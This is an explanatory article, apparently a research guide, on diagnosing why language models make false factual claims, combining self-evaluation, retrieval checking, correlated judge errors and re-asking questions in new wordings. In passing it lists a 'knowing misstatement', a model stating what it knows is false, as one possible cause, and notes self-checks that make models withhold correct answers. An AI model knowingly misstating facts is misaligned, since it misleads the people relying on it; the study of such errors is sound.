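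The recognition rates probably overstate how well self-evaluation works in general. The researchers asked only about false claims, so the rates don't show how often the models would have rejected true ones. The researchers also deliberately chose questions that are hard to answer without intermediate steps. When the prompt told the models to think step by step, errors on the senator questions disappeared and errors on the other two sets fell sharply. An investigator should still ask about each claim in a new session, without the text that led up to it.

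Longer answers give another reason to do this. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied runs of unsupported claims in text from open models. In four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims in a run than on the first. The later claims were also nearly four times as common. A detector set to catch the first error could therefore miss many of the later ones.

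Chakrabarti also argues that larger models snowball faster, but this depends on how one measures the increase. On one test set, the smallest Qwen3 model's rate of unsupported claims rose from 63% at the start of its answers to about 72% at the end, a relative increase of 14%. The rate for the largest model, with 32 billion weights, rose from 11% to about 28%, a relative increase of 153%. In percentage points, these increases are about 9 and 17, and a mid-sized model had the largest increase, at about 23. Larger models still made fewer unsupported claims overall on this test set.

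Recognising an error also seems to depend on having the relevant knowledge. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025), models paraphrased true sentences and then changed one key word to make them false, such as turning a musician from Scotland into one from Ireland. The same model then judged both versions. GPT-3.5 Turbo detected only 22% of the false sentences when it answered directly, but 58% when it reasoned first. It detected over 80% of those about geography and companies, and under 40% of those about people and entertainment.

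To test the role of knowledge, Kadotani and colleagues sorted the sentences into 20 groups by the number of Wikipedia page views for their subjects and objects. More popular groups had higher detection rates, with a rank correlation of 0.57, but popularity is only a proxy for what the model has stored. The errors were also written on request and may not be very natural. When the researchers hid the false word and asked the model to fill the gap, it chose that word only 3% of the time. They take this as support for their method because it is above the chance rate of 0.8%, but it also means that the model would not have produced most of the false sentences by itself.

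Mancoridis and Hitzig tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. A model first generated something with a required property, such as an example of a concept, and then judged whether its own output had that property. The researchers corrected the agreement rate *C* for the rate *p* expected by chance:

adjusted agreement = (*C* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

A model that agrees with itself 75% of the time on a yes/no test scores 0.5. Across ten models, the average score was 0.89 for judging a valid example and 0.60 for judging a list of true examples. In one failure, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the six-yard line at a soccer stadium as an example, listed its attributes, and then denied that the example had all of them.

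The researchers compared these scores with how often each model reproduced medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more self-consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy on medical exam questions. With only ten models, this link could easily have another cause, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to say yes. Within a single model, they found no clear relationship between consistency on a concept and mistakes on it. High consistency is therefore a poor reason to trust a model, and it doesn't show which of its answers need checking.

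### Repeated errors, familiar text and prompt wording

The main weakness of consistency checks is that a model can repeat a mistake. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT several times whether 3691 is prime. It kept saying no, though it gave different factors. When they reworded the question, for example by asking whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, the model correctly said that the number is prime. A consistency check can also flag a correct answer, because random sampling can produce wrong alternatives even when the model's most likely answer is right.

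Instead of repeating the same question, the SAC3 method asks up to ten reworded versions and checks whether the answers match the original answer. On questions about prime numbers and US senators, checking repeated answers to the original question had AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.56, and rewording raised both above 0.99. The gain was much smaller on two sets of ordinary questions, from 0.74 to 0.81 and from 0.71 to 0.77. These smaller gains are a better guide to normal use, because the near-perfect results come from artificial tests in which the right answer is always "yes" in one set and always "no" in the other. Most of the benefit came from the first few rewordings.

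Rewording a question probably won't expose a falsehood that the model has learned and repeats for every wording. Consistency and other confidence signals can also be unreliable for questions that have no answer.

Models also tend to rate their own text as plausible. In experiments by Kadavath and colleagues, models of every size judged answers from smaller models more easily than answers from larger ones. The answers a model has just generated may be borderline cases that it can't easily classify as true or false, or the model may be overconfident about them. Using a second model reduces the dependence on one set of weights, but Mancoridis and Hitzig cite research showing that leading models often make the same mistakes. The second model may also lack the fact. In the SAC3 experiments, two smaller models refused to answer many of the senator questions, so they added little as checkers there.

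Small changes to the prompt can also alter the result. Kadavath and colleagues found that replacing one option in a multiple-choice question with "none of the above" reduced accuracy and calibration. In the study by Kadotani and colleagues, asking for reasoning before the verdict more than doubled the share of errors that GPT-3.5 Turbo caught. An investigator should therefore choose one prompt, test it on known answers, and keep it fixed. Otherwise, a difference between the model's verdicts on two claims may come from the prompt.

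### Collect the self-evaluation before showing the evidence

Showing the model the retrieved passages before asking it to re-evaluate its answer can help correct the answer, but the evaluation then can't be used to diagnose why the original answer was unsupported. Kadavath and colleagues asked a model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and its P(IK) was 18%. When they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%. The model's weights had not changed, so the increase reflected its ability to find the answer in the article.

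The same thing would happen with P(True) or repeated answers if the model could read the evidence. Its verdict would be based on the same passages as the retrieval check, so agreement between the two would no longer be independent evidence about stored knowledge. Poor evidence could mislead both. When Kadavath and colleagues added incorrect hints to maths problems, P(IK) was lower than with good hints, but the incorrect hints still partly fooled the model.

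The self-evaluation should therefore come first, in a new session with search turned off and no retrieved documents in the prompt. If the original question included a document, the investigator can collect one self-evaluation with the document and one without it. Only the one without it bears on parametric knowledge. The investigator should save these results before running the retrieval check, and keep them even if the model's evaluation changes after it is given the evidence.

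## Combine the two signals and read their agreement and disagreement

For each claim, the investigator now has the model's evaluation of its own answer, saved before any search, and the verdict of the retrieval check. Together, these results suggest which causes of an error are more likely and what to test next, though neither identifies the cause by itself.

To combine the two signals, the investigator first sorts the self-evaluations into three groups. A model *stands by* a claim if it judges the claim true in a new session and gives the same answer when asked again. It *rejects* a claim if it judges the claim false. Everything else counts as *doubt*, including a hedge in the answer, an intermediate P(True), or repeated answers that name different bands. The investigator should set the cut-offs using questions with known answers.

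Masimov and colleagues used a separate label in their correction step for claims that stayed unchanged despite a refutation. Keeping a claim at that stage doesn't count as standing by it here.

### The nine combinations

In the table, a *recognised gap* is missing knowledge that the self-evaluation reflects, and an *unrecognised gap* is missing knowledge that it doesn't.

| Retrieval verdict | The model | Causes that remain possible | Next test |
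|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | stands by it | Learned falsehood, unrecognised gap, inaccessible knowledge, checker error | Reread the evidence, then ask in other words |
| Contradicted | doubts it | Recognised gap, inaccessible knowledge, slip | Ask several more times, then in other words |
| Contradicted | rejects it | Slip, recognised gap, knowing misstatement | Ask the question again, then compare the answer with the model's reasoning |
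| Not found | stands by it | True claim that the sources omit, learned falsehood, unrecognised gap | Search other sources and check that the question has an answer |
| Not found | doubts it | Guess, weakly stored true fact | Search other sources, then ask again |
| Not found | rejects it | Guess, slip, knowing misstatement | Look in the model's reasoning for an admission that it didn't know |
| Supported | stands by it | Usually no error; sometimes a falsehood that the model and the source share | Have a person review a sample |
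| Supported | doubts it | Lucky guess, weakly stored fact, harmless variation in wording | Group the repeated answers by meaning |
| Supported | rejects it | Overcautious self-evaluation, lucky guess, checker error | Reread the evidence and repeat the self-evaluation |

Reasoning failures and misread documents have no separate row because either can occur in any row. For example, a model that reaches a conclusion through faulty reasoning can later affirm or reject it.

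The "not found" rows only work if the checker is allowed to return that verdict. Su, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, describe what happens when it has to choose between true and false without evidence. A model correctly answered that Taylor Momsen played Cindy Lou Who in the 2000 film *How the Grinch Stole Christmas*. The search found nothing about her, and the checker called the answer a hallucination. For another question the search again found nothing useful, and the checker accepted the wrong composers for the theme from the television series *S.W.A.T.*

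Self-evaluation also produces false alarms, rejecting claims that are supported. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) tested two kinds of self-check on trivia questions, using models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. Both reduced wrong answers but also led the models to withhold correct ones. One check withheld an answer whenever repeated samples disagreed, and its unnecessary refusals were most common in the smaller models.

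### Rejected answers and defended answers

Suppose the check contradicts "The Stone Roses", and the model also judges that answer false when asked about it in a new session. A learned falsehood is then unlikely, because a model that had stored the wrong band should judge it correct. A slip fits well, because the model can use the right fact when it judges the claim on its own. GPT-4's false claim about the factors of 9677 was an error of this kind.

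A recognised gap fits too, if the model guesses and then gives the guess a low rating. So does a knowing misstatement.

Asking the original question ten more times should separate a slip from a gap. Most of the new answers should name Oasis if the error was a slip, but they should vary across several bands or include admissions of ignorance if it was a gap. Neither result shows that the model knowingly misstated the answer. That requires evidence from the time of writing, such as reasoning that records a failed search. Rejection alone is a poor reason to suspect a knowing misstatement, because slips and guesses also produce it.

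If the model instead stands by the contradicted answer, a slip becomes unlikely. The model may have learned a falsehood, it may have an unrecognised gap and produce the same plausible filler every time, or the checker may be wrong. Inaccessible knowledge is also possible, because a model can defend an answer under one wording and give the right one under another. Zhang and colleagues reported that ChatGPT did this with the prime number 3691, and that it was consistently wrong about whether pi is smaller than 3.2.

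Rereading the evidence should come first in this situation because it is usually quick and may show that there is no error to explain. How often that happens depends on the error rates of both signals.

### An invented example with 1,000 claims

In this example with invented numbers, a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 150 are false. The checker flags 85% of the false claims and 8% of the true ones. For simplicity, the model's self-evaluation either endorses a claim or doesn't, and it endorses 95% of the true claims and 50% of the false ones. The two signals err independently, so the model endorses half of the false claims whether or not the checker flagged them.

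The checker flags about 196 claims, 128 of them false and 68 true. Adding the self-evaluation gives four groups:

| Group | False claims | True claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, endorsed by the model | 64 | 65 | 50% |
| Flagged, rejected by the model | 64 | 3 | 5% |
| Passed, endorsed by the model | 11 | 743 | 99% |
| Passed, rejected by the model | 11 | 39 | 78% |

Half of the flagged claims that the model endorses are correct, compared with 5% of those it rejects. Bayes' rule shows where the difference comes from. Writing the odds as false claims to true claims,

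odds after both signals = starting odds × (checker's rate on false claims ÷ its rate on true claims) × (model's rate on false claims ÷ its rate on true claims)

Each "rate" is how often a signal gives a particular result. The starting odds that a claim is false are 150 to 850, or 0.18. A flag multiplies them by 0.85 ÷ 0.08, or 10.6, which gives 1.9. A rejection then multiplies the 1.9 by 0.50 ÷ 0.05, or 10, which gives nearly 19 to 1. An endorsement instead multiplies the 1.9 by 0.50 ÷ 0.95, or 0.53, which lowers the odds to about even.

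In this example, the model seldom rejects a true claim but endorses half of the false ones, so its rejection is strong evidence and its endorsement is weak evidence. Rejection would be much less informative if the model rejected many true claims. An investigator therefore needs both error rates for the model being studied, which a single accuracy figure doesn't provide.

The checker in this example is better than some real ones. Two checkers in the study by Hobbs and Hinson caught about 67% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 11% of supported ones. At those rates, 64% of the flagged claims that the model endorses would be correct, compared with about 8% of the flagged claims it rejects.

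The arithmetic separates true claims from false ones but doesn't identify what caused the false ones. The 64 false claims that the checker flags and the model endorses could be any mix of learned falsehoods, unrecognised gaps and failures of recall. However, labelling all 128 or so claims in that group "learned falsehood" would be wrong at least half the time.

### What correlated errors change

Independence between the two signals is a convenient assumption that can fail. The model and the checker may both accept a false claim because they rely on the same inaccurate web page. When the subject is obscure, both may reject a true claim, the model because it learned the fact only weakly and the checker because its search found the wrong person.

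*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) gives a formula for the overlap between two judges' decisions that also works for errors. Applied separately to the true claims and the false ones, it is

shared-error covariance = P(both wrong) − P(checker wrong) × P(model wrong)

On the 150 false claims in the example, the checker is wrong 15% of the time and the model 50%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 7.5% of the claims, or about 11. Suppose both are instead wrong on 12%, or 18 claims. The covariance of their errors is then 0.12 − 0.075 = 0.045, and the correlation is about 0.25. With the same correlation on the 850 true claims, both wrongly reject 16, compared with 3 if their errors were independent.

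| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and endorsed: share correct | 50% | 48% |
| Flagged and rejected: share correct | 5% | 18% |
| Passed and endorsed: share false | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Passed and rejected: share false | 22% | 15% |

Nearly all the loss in accuracy is in the groups where the two signals agree. When both signals are negative for a claim, the chance that they are wrong more than triples. When both are positive, the number of undetected errors rises from 11 to 18. The group of flagged claims that the model rates as correct shrinks, but the proportion that are actually correct stays almost the same.

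If the checker's and the model's errors on false claims were as strongly correlated as these error rates allow, about 0.42, the model would endorse every false claim that the checker misses. Every claim that the checker passed and the model rejected would then be true, so an investigator who searched those claims for the checker's mistakes would find none.

### How often models and checkers share errors

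Research on language models acting as judges suggests that a correlation of 0.25 is plausible enough to worry about. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. More accurate models had more errors in common, even after the researchers accounted for the company behind each model.

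They also used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The judging model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it shared the mistake. A retrieval checker that falls back on its own memory when a search fails would have the same problem.

Results for newer models are no more reassuring. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. To express the loss of information, the researchers convert *n* judges with average error correlation *ρ* into an equivalent number of independent ones:

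*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For these three judges, the result is 1.4. Two signals with a correlation of 0.25 would count as 1.6 independent ones. This number shows how much confidence agreement justifies, but Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

Choosing a checker from a different company may not help much. Among the six leading models in the study, errors correlated at 0.42 between models from different companies and at 0.40 between three models from Google. The correlation between leading models and small open models was much lower, at 0.07, but the small models were right only about 66% of the time. A mixed panel of eleven judges, deciding by majority vote, did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 did by themselves (91.5% against 93.3%).

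Some shared "errors" may be faults in the reference labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automatic judge. The paper's possible explanations include shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters, but its data weren't enough to distinguish between them. If a label is wrong, two judges that both assess the claim correctly will both be marked wrong.

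None of these studies measured the correlation that matters most here, between a model's self-evaluation and a checker that reads retrieved evidence. We might expect less overlap, since a checker that has the right passage relies less on memory.

### Studies that use both signals on the same answers

Su and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They had two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, answer questions from five public datasets. They then compared 13 detection methods based on the model's own signals to four checkers that search Wikipedia. A larger model, given the reference answer, labelled each answer right or wrong, and human reviewers agreed with at least 97% of its labels.

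When a method of one kind misjudged an answer, a method of the other kind was right 63% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for a second method of the same kind. The 63% is a modest result, because two unrelated methods that were each right 63% of the time would produce the same figure.

By a rough estimate from the published averages, a retrieval checker and a self-evaluation method were both wrong on about 12% of answers, compared with about 10% if their errors were independent. For two self-evaluation methods, the estimate is 15%, compared with 9% under independence. This mildly supports treating retrieval and self-evaluation signals as nearly independent. However, the figures combine missed errors with false alarms, so an oversensitive checker and an undersensitive self-evaluation could look independent and still miss the same claims.

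Su and colleagues also built a detector that accepts the checker's verdict when it is "supported" or "contradicted". When the checker doesn't find enough evidence, the detector uses the model's token probabilities. Averaged over the six test sets, its AUROC for Llama was 0.79, compared with 0.62 for the retrieval check alone and 0.72 for the token probabilities alone. The improvement for Qwen was smaller, from 0.68 and 0.66 for the single signals to 0.73, and on three of the six sets one of the single signals did better than the combination.

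That design makes sense for finding errors, but it discards information that a diagnosis needs. The detector stops using the self-evaluation once the evidence contradicts a claim, but at that point, whether the model defends or rejects its answer points to different causes. Ceccarelli and colleagues blended the signals even earlier by giving the search results to the model before sampling the answers for a consistency check. The accuracy of the best version of that check rose by 0 to 5 percentage points on samples of 100 questions. Agreement among such answers partly reflects the search results, so it isn't separate evidence about the model.

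Su and colleagues didn't assign causes to the errors, and few studies appear to have done so for each combination of verdict and self-evaluation. The nine-way table is therefore based mostly on reasoning about what each cause should produce, though experiments support some parts of it.

### DECK: consistency against token confidence

Some of that support comes from Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, which crosses two self-evaluation signals with each other. One is consistency among repeated answers, and the other is the confidence visible in token probabilities. The name comes from the four resulting types of wrong answer:

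| | Answers vary | Answers repeat |
|---|---|---|
| **High token confidence** | *Drift*: a different confident wrong answer each time | *Entrenched*: the same confident wrong answer each time |
| **Low token confidence** | *Confabulation*: a different low-confidence wrong answer each time | *Knotted*: the same low-confidence wrong answer each time |

"Confabulation" has a narrower meaning here than in Farquhar and colleagues' work because it also requires low token confidence. Under this scheme, a consistency check should miss Entrenched and Knotted answers, and token probabilities should miss Entrenched and Drift answers. Catching an Entrenched answer would take a separate judge that hasn't learned the same mistake.

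Chauhan tested three models, Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, on about 500 questions from each of four datasets:

- TriviaQA contains ordinary trivia.
- HaluEval contains questions selected to provoke hallucinations.
- PopQA asks about people and things of varying fame.
- SelfAware supplied only its unanswerable questions.

He scored the answers in fifteen ways: six consistency measures, five measures based on token probabilities (including P(True)) and four judging models. For each model and dataset, he used the best-performing measure of each kind. He set each measure's threshold to maximize the share of wrong answers flagged minus the share of right answers flagged.

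To measure how far two detectors *A* and *B* complement each other, he counted disagreements among the wrong answers only:

*C_H*(*A*, *B*) = (wrong answers that exactly one of the two flags) ÷ (all wrong answers)

Llama-3-8B got 205 trivia questions wrong. The consistency measure flagged 142 of these answers and P(True) flagged 147. Consistency alone flagged 23 and P(True) alone flagged 28, so *C_H* = 51 ÷ 205, or about 0.25. By subtraction, both flagged 119 and neither flagged 35. Those 35 are the Entrenched answers, about one error in six. *C_H* doesn't count them, so it doesn't measure how many errors both detectors miss.

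Disagreements between the consistency and token measures must fall under Drift or Knotted, because the same two measures define the types. Comparing either measure with a judge is a fairer test, and *C_H* for these pairs ranged from 0.04 to 0.57. For Llama on PopQA, 72% of the disagreements between the consistency measure and the judge involved repeated answers, where the scheme predicts that consistency checks fail. The pattern was less clear elsewhere, and GPT-4o's disagreements on the same dataset mostly fell under Confabulation.

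Errors were also harder to detect in the stronger models. On TriviaQA, the best measure of each kind had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.84 for Llama, but only 0.65 to 0.68 for GPT-4o.

### Why a knowledge gap has no single signature

Chauhan then checked where questions with known properties ended up. The groups relevant to missing knowledge are the 500 unanswerable questions and 115 PopQA questions about rare subjects, whose Wikipedia pages had at most 100 views a month.

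| Questions | Model | Drift | Entrenched | Confabulation | Knotted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | Llama-3-8B | 27% | 62% | 8% | 3% |
| Unanswerable | GPT-4o | 0% | 72% | 0% | 28% |
| Unanswerable | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0% | 71% | 0% | 29% |
| Rare subjects | Llama-3-8B | 9% | 13% | 50% | 28% |
| Rare subjects | GPT-4o | 20% | 30% | 38% | 12% |
| Rare subjects | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 11% | 31% | 38% | 19% |

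Unanswerable questions mostly led to confident answers that count as repeated, while half or more of the answers about rare subjects varied. The model probably lacked an answer in both cases. An investigator who relied on varying answers to identify knowledge gaps would therefore miss many of them, and would mislabel those gaps as learned falsehoods if they took a confident, repeated answer as proof of one.

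A model can repeat the same answer when it has a knowledge gap it doesn't recognise. Chauhan suggests that question templates can cause this. PopQA uses fixed templates, such as "What is X's occupation?". When a model doesn't know the person, it may settle on a common answer for that template, such as "politician", and give it every time.

The Llama results support this conclusion better than the others. For GPT-4o and Gemini on the unanswerable questions, the selected consistency measure was exact word match, which was zero for every question. The threshold then put all 500 questions on the "repeat" side, so the split between Entrenched and Knotted for these two models shows only that about 72% and 71% of their answers had high token confidence, not whether the models repeated themselves.

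P(True) did badly on the unanswerable questions. For GPT-4o, its AUROC fell from 0.675 on trivia to 0.331, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because P(True) tended to be higher for invented answers than for admissions of uncertainty. Thirteen of the fifteen measures scored below 0.5 for GPT-4o, and no combination of measures worked reliably for any of the three models. Chauhan recommends refusing such questions or sending them to retrieval before any scoring. Signals from inside the model did little better. A simple classifier reading one of Llama's early layers reached an AUROC of 0.63.

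The fall to 0.331 may exaggerate the problem. On these questions only an expression of uncertainty counted as correct, and GPT-4o gave just 47 of them. "I don't know" isn't really an answer that can be true, so a low P(True) for it is understandable. The grading program also looked for set phrases such as "no definitive answer", so it would have counted as a fabrication any reply that explained in other words why the question has no answer.

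How well P(True) works can also vary a lot between studies. On trivia questions, Chauhan measured an AUROC of 0.79 for Llama-3-8B, while Su and colleagues measured 0.39 for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. The models and question samples differ, but such a large gap suggests that the prompt or the scoring matters too.

DECK has several other limits as a diagnostic tool. The shares in the table count right and wrong answers together. This hardly affects the results for unanswerable questions, but it matters for famous subjects, where 53% to 87% of answers were classified as Entrenched and many were presumably correct. Chauhan refitted the thresholds for each model and dataset, so "high confidence" doesn't mean the same thing across sets of questions. When he fitted the thresholds on part of the data and applied them to the rest, the most common type changed in only one of twelve comparisons,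 though some shares moved by as much as 12 points. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and results for current ones could differ.

The judges in DECK also worked without retrieval, so they could have the same knowledge gap they were supposed to detect. A search might have contradicted the invented answer or found nothing to support it.

An unanswerable question is different from one whose answer the model never learned. DECK doesn't test whether a model has stored the answer to a particular question, while HACK, by Simhi and colleagues, examines knowledge and certainty separately. Without such a test, when a model repeatedly gives a confident wrong answer, it may never have learned the fact, may have learned a falsehood, or may be able to recall the fact if the question is worded differently.

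## Re-ask the question to separate missing knowledge from knowledge the model failed to use

A model that confidently names the Stone Roses every time may still name Oasis if the question is asked in another form. A correct answer suggests that the model could recall the fact without an outside source. If every form fails, missing knowledge becomes more likely, although the weights may still contain the fact if the wordings tried didn't elicit it.

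### How to run the test

The procedure below mostly follows Kim and colleagues, who define semantic illusions and confabulations by this test. HACK also used repeated prompting to test for knowledge.

1. Confirm the right answer by rereading the evidence behind the retrieval verdict.
2. Write about ten new wordings that ask for the same fact and add no hint. "Which band made its live debut at the Boardwalk club?" is fair, but mentioning the Gallagher brothers would give the answer away.
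3. Vary the instruction. Three of the instructions in the study ask for a short answer in different words. A fourth adds "If uncertain, say: I don't know", and its results belong in a separate column because it changes how readily the model admits doubt.
4. Vary the sampling. Use *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely next token, and a few settings that allow less likely ones.
5. Ask each version in a new session without search or documents, as for the self-evaluation.
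6. Grade each reply as right, wrong or unsure, and accept other names for the same answer.
7. Label the question by the rule in the next subsection, and keep a record of every answer, including the wrong ones.

For step 2, an investigator who can read the model's probabilities can check for hints directly. If *A* is the right answer, *Q* the original question and *V* a new wording, the information added by the new wording is

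Δ*I* = log P(*A* | *V*) − log P(*A* | *Q*)

Kim and colleagues found that this quantity centred near zero, both for questions where some wording corrected the model's answer and for questions where none did. Hints therefore probably don't explain the corrections in general, though an average near zero could hide a few wordings that helped.

Step 6 needs more care than it seems to. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a model had answered correctly before additional training and incorrectly afterwards, judged by exact comparison with the reference answer. In 77.3% of cases, the new answer failed because of its format or length. Adding four solved examples to the prompt recovered 90% of the 300 answers. An investigator who trusted the exact comparison might have concluded that the training had erased the facts.

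### The formal labels

Kim and colleagues call the original prompt *c*₀ and the set of all other test conditions *V*(*Q*). A condition is one combination of wording, instruction and sampling setting. With 30 paraphrases, three instructions and five sampling settings, each question has 450 conditions, or 600 with the instruction that invites "I don't know". If the model answers the original prompt correctly, there is no error to classify. Otherwise, the question gets one of three labels:

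- **Semantic illusion**: the model answers correctly under at least one condition.
- **Expressed uncertainty**: the model never answers correctly, and under at least one condition it says that it doesn't know or is unsure.
- **Confabulation**: the model never answers correctly and never expresses uncertainty under any condition, including the original one.

Under these rules, a model that first says "I don't know" and later names Oasis gets the label "semantic illusion", although its original answer wasn't a confident error. A single admission of doubt among hundreds of wrong answers also changes the label from "confabulation" to "expressed uncertainty". For a diagnosis, it makes sense to record the model's original answer alongside the label.

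The invitation to say "I don't know" changed the labels a lot. Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, two fairly small open models, on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. With ten paraphrases per question, the shares were:

| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
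| Answer only, plus one that allows "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

Nearly all the confabulations became expressed uncertainty, though the models had learned nothing new. The combined share of questions they never answered correctly fell only from 38% to 36%. That combined share is the better figure for estimating how much a model can't recall. The researchers assembled the question set to study these categories, so the shares may differ in ordinary use.

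### Why more wordings can only lower the confabulation rate

If the model fails under the earlier wordings but answers correctly under a new one, the question moves from "confabulation" to "semantic illusion". Later failures don't move it back, so testing more wordings can only lower the measured share of confabulations or leave it unchanged. That share is therefore an upper bound on the share of confident errors where the model can't give the right answer under any wording.

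Kim and colleagues tested how many paraphrases are needed for stable labels by drawing smaller sets from the full 30. With about ten, agreement with the labels from the full set reached a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.8, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Sampling affected the labels less than the text of the answers. Llama gave exactly the same text under different conditions only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time. The researchers therefore recommend using about ten paraphrases with greedy or low-temperature sampling, and they advise others to check that the labels are stable on their own data.

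Ten wordings can still mislabel a single question. The median semantic illusion was correct on only 17% of the 30 paraphrases for Gemma and 13% for Llama, or about five and four paraphrases. If *c* of *n* wordings succeed, the chance that a random selection of *k* includes at least one success is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. This is the standard formula for a measure called *pass@k*, which *LUMOS* (2026) describes. With four successes among 30 wordings, ten wordings find one 82% of the time and miss them all 18% of the time. With only one success among 30, they miss it two times in three. Varying the instruction and sampling should reduce these misses, but a question that matters deserves a second set of wordings before anyone concludes that the model can't answer it.

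The true share of missing facts could be higher than the confabulation rate, because a model that lacks a fact can guess it correctly on one of its many attempts, and its error is then not counted as a confabulation.

### What the labels predict about remedies

To see whether the labels matter in practice, Kim and colleagues applied 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations to the same questions. The methods saw only the original prompt, without the paraphrases or labels. Seven of them detect errors by estimating uncertainty. The table gives average results for the uncertainty-based methods:

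| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed, answer-only labels | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Errors missed, "I don't know" allowed | 50% | 36% | 31% |
| Detected errors corrected, answer-only labels | 4% | 30% | 0% |
| Detected errors corrected, "I don't know" allowed | 2% | 30% | 0.4% |

The difference in correction is the clearest result. The differences in detection are less certain because miss rates varied widely between methods, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points. Across all 14 methods, confabulations were missed slightly more often than semantic illusions, and the gap widened when the models could say "I don't know".

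Only methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected a meaningful share of confabulations, about 20%, and they corrected a larger share of semantic illusions. We might expect the reverse if every confabulation were simply a gap in the model's knowledge. Perhaps the methods often failed to supply the missing fact, which would make sense if confabulations involve more obscure subjects.

This comparison may be circular. Kim and colleagues define confabulations as errors that survive changes to the prompt, so methods that work by changing the prompt should fail on them. The researchers reply that the gap also appears for methods that don't paraphrase, including some that alter the model's internal computation. That answers part of the objection, but a question the model already gets right on one attempt in seven may be easier to correct by any method, whatever the weights contain. The labels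 are useful for choosing a remedy, but they give only indirect evidence about whether the model has stored the answer.

### WikiProfile: test storage and recall separately

Calderon and colleagues test more directly whether a model has stored a fact, using WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions per fact. They tested 13 models and graded more than four million responses.

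To test whether a model has stored a fact, the researchers give it the text that comes before the fact in Wikipedia, typically about 100 words, and have it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. For the Oasis fact, the model would be given the article text leading up to the name of the club where the band first played. They expect a model trained on this passage to recall the fact most easily in its original context.

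To test whether the model can use the fact, the researchers remove the passage and ask four questions. Two are *direct* questions, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and two are *reverse* questions, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Each pair has one question worded closely to Wikipedia and one worded more naturally.

The model answers every question eight times. If *c* answers are correct and *i* are incorrect, the grade for question *q* is

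*g*(*q*) = *c* / (*c* + *i*)

A fact counts as stored if *g*(*q*) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two questions with the passage. It counts as known only if *g*(*q*) is above 0.5 for all four questions without it. The researchers run the storage test without *thinking*, their term for intermediate text that the model writes before its answer, so that the model has less chance to work the fact out. They run the four knowledge questions both with and without thinking, which gives five profiles. The percentages for three of the models are:

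| Profile | What the tests show | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | Not stored, not known | 4.0% | 1.6% | 35.3% |
| Recall failure | Stored, not known even with thinking | 12.2% | 10.9% | 32.8% |
| Direct recall | Stored, known without thinking | 61.6% | 72.2% | 23.6% |
| Recall with thinking | Stored, known only with thinking | 21.5% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
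| Inference without encoding | Not stored, known with thinking | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini-3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Recall failures accounted for three quarters of the facts GPT-5 failed to know even with thinking. In the Gemma 3 family, storage failures fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, but the larger models still couldn't recall much of what they had stored.

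Rare facts show the same pattern. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, compared with 99.5% from the most visited fifth. Without thinking, it could recall 63% of the rare facts it had stored and 85% of the popular ones. An investigator who assumes that a strong model lacks a fact because the subject is obscure will often be wrong, at least for facts on Wikipedia.

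These figures probably overstate how much models know about the wider world. Wikipedia is a common source of training text, and its facts are more prominent than much of what users ask about, such as Adam Kalai's birthday. A 100-word passage can also help a model guess the answer. Calderon and colleagues selected facts that should be hard to guess from the context, but they couldn't inspect the leading models' weights to confirm the facts were stored there.

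### Why wording matters in one study and not in the other

Kim and colleagues found that for 62% of the errors they labelled, the model gave the right answer under at least one condition. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests for an effect of phrasing, covering every model with and without thinking, and found no significant difference. Gemma 3 12B was in both studies, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain why the results differ.

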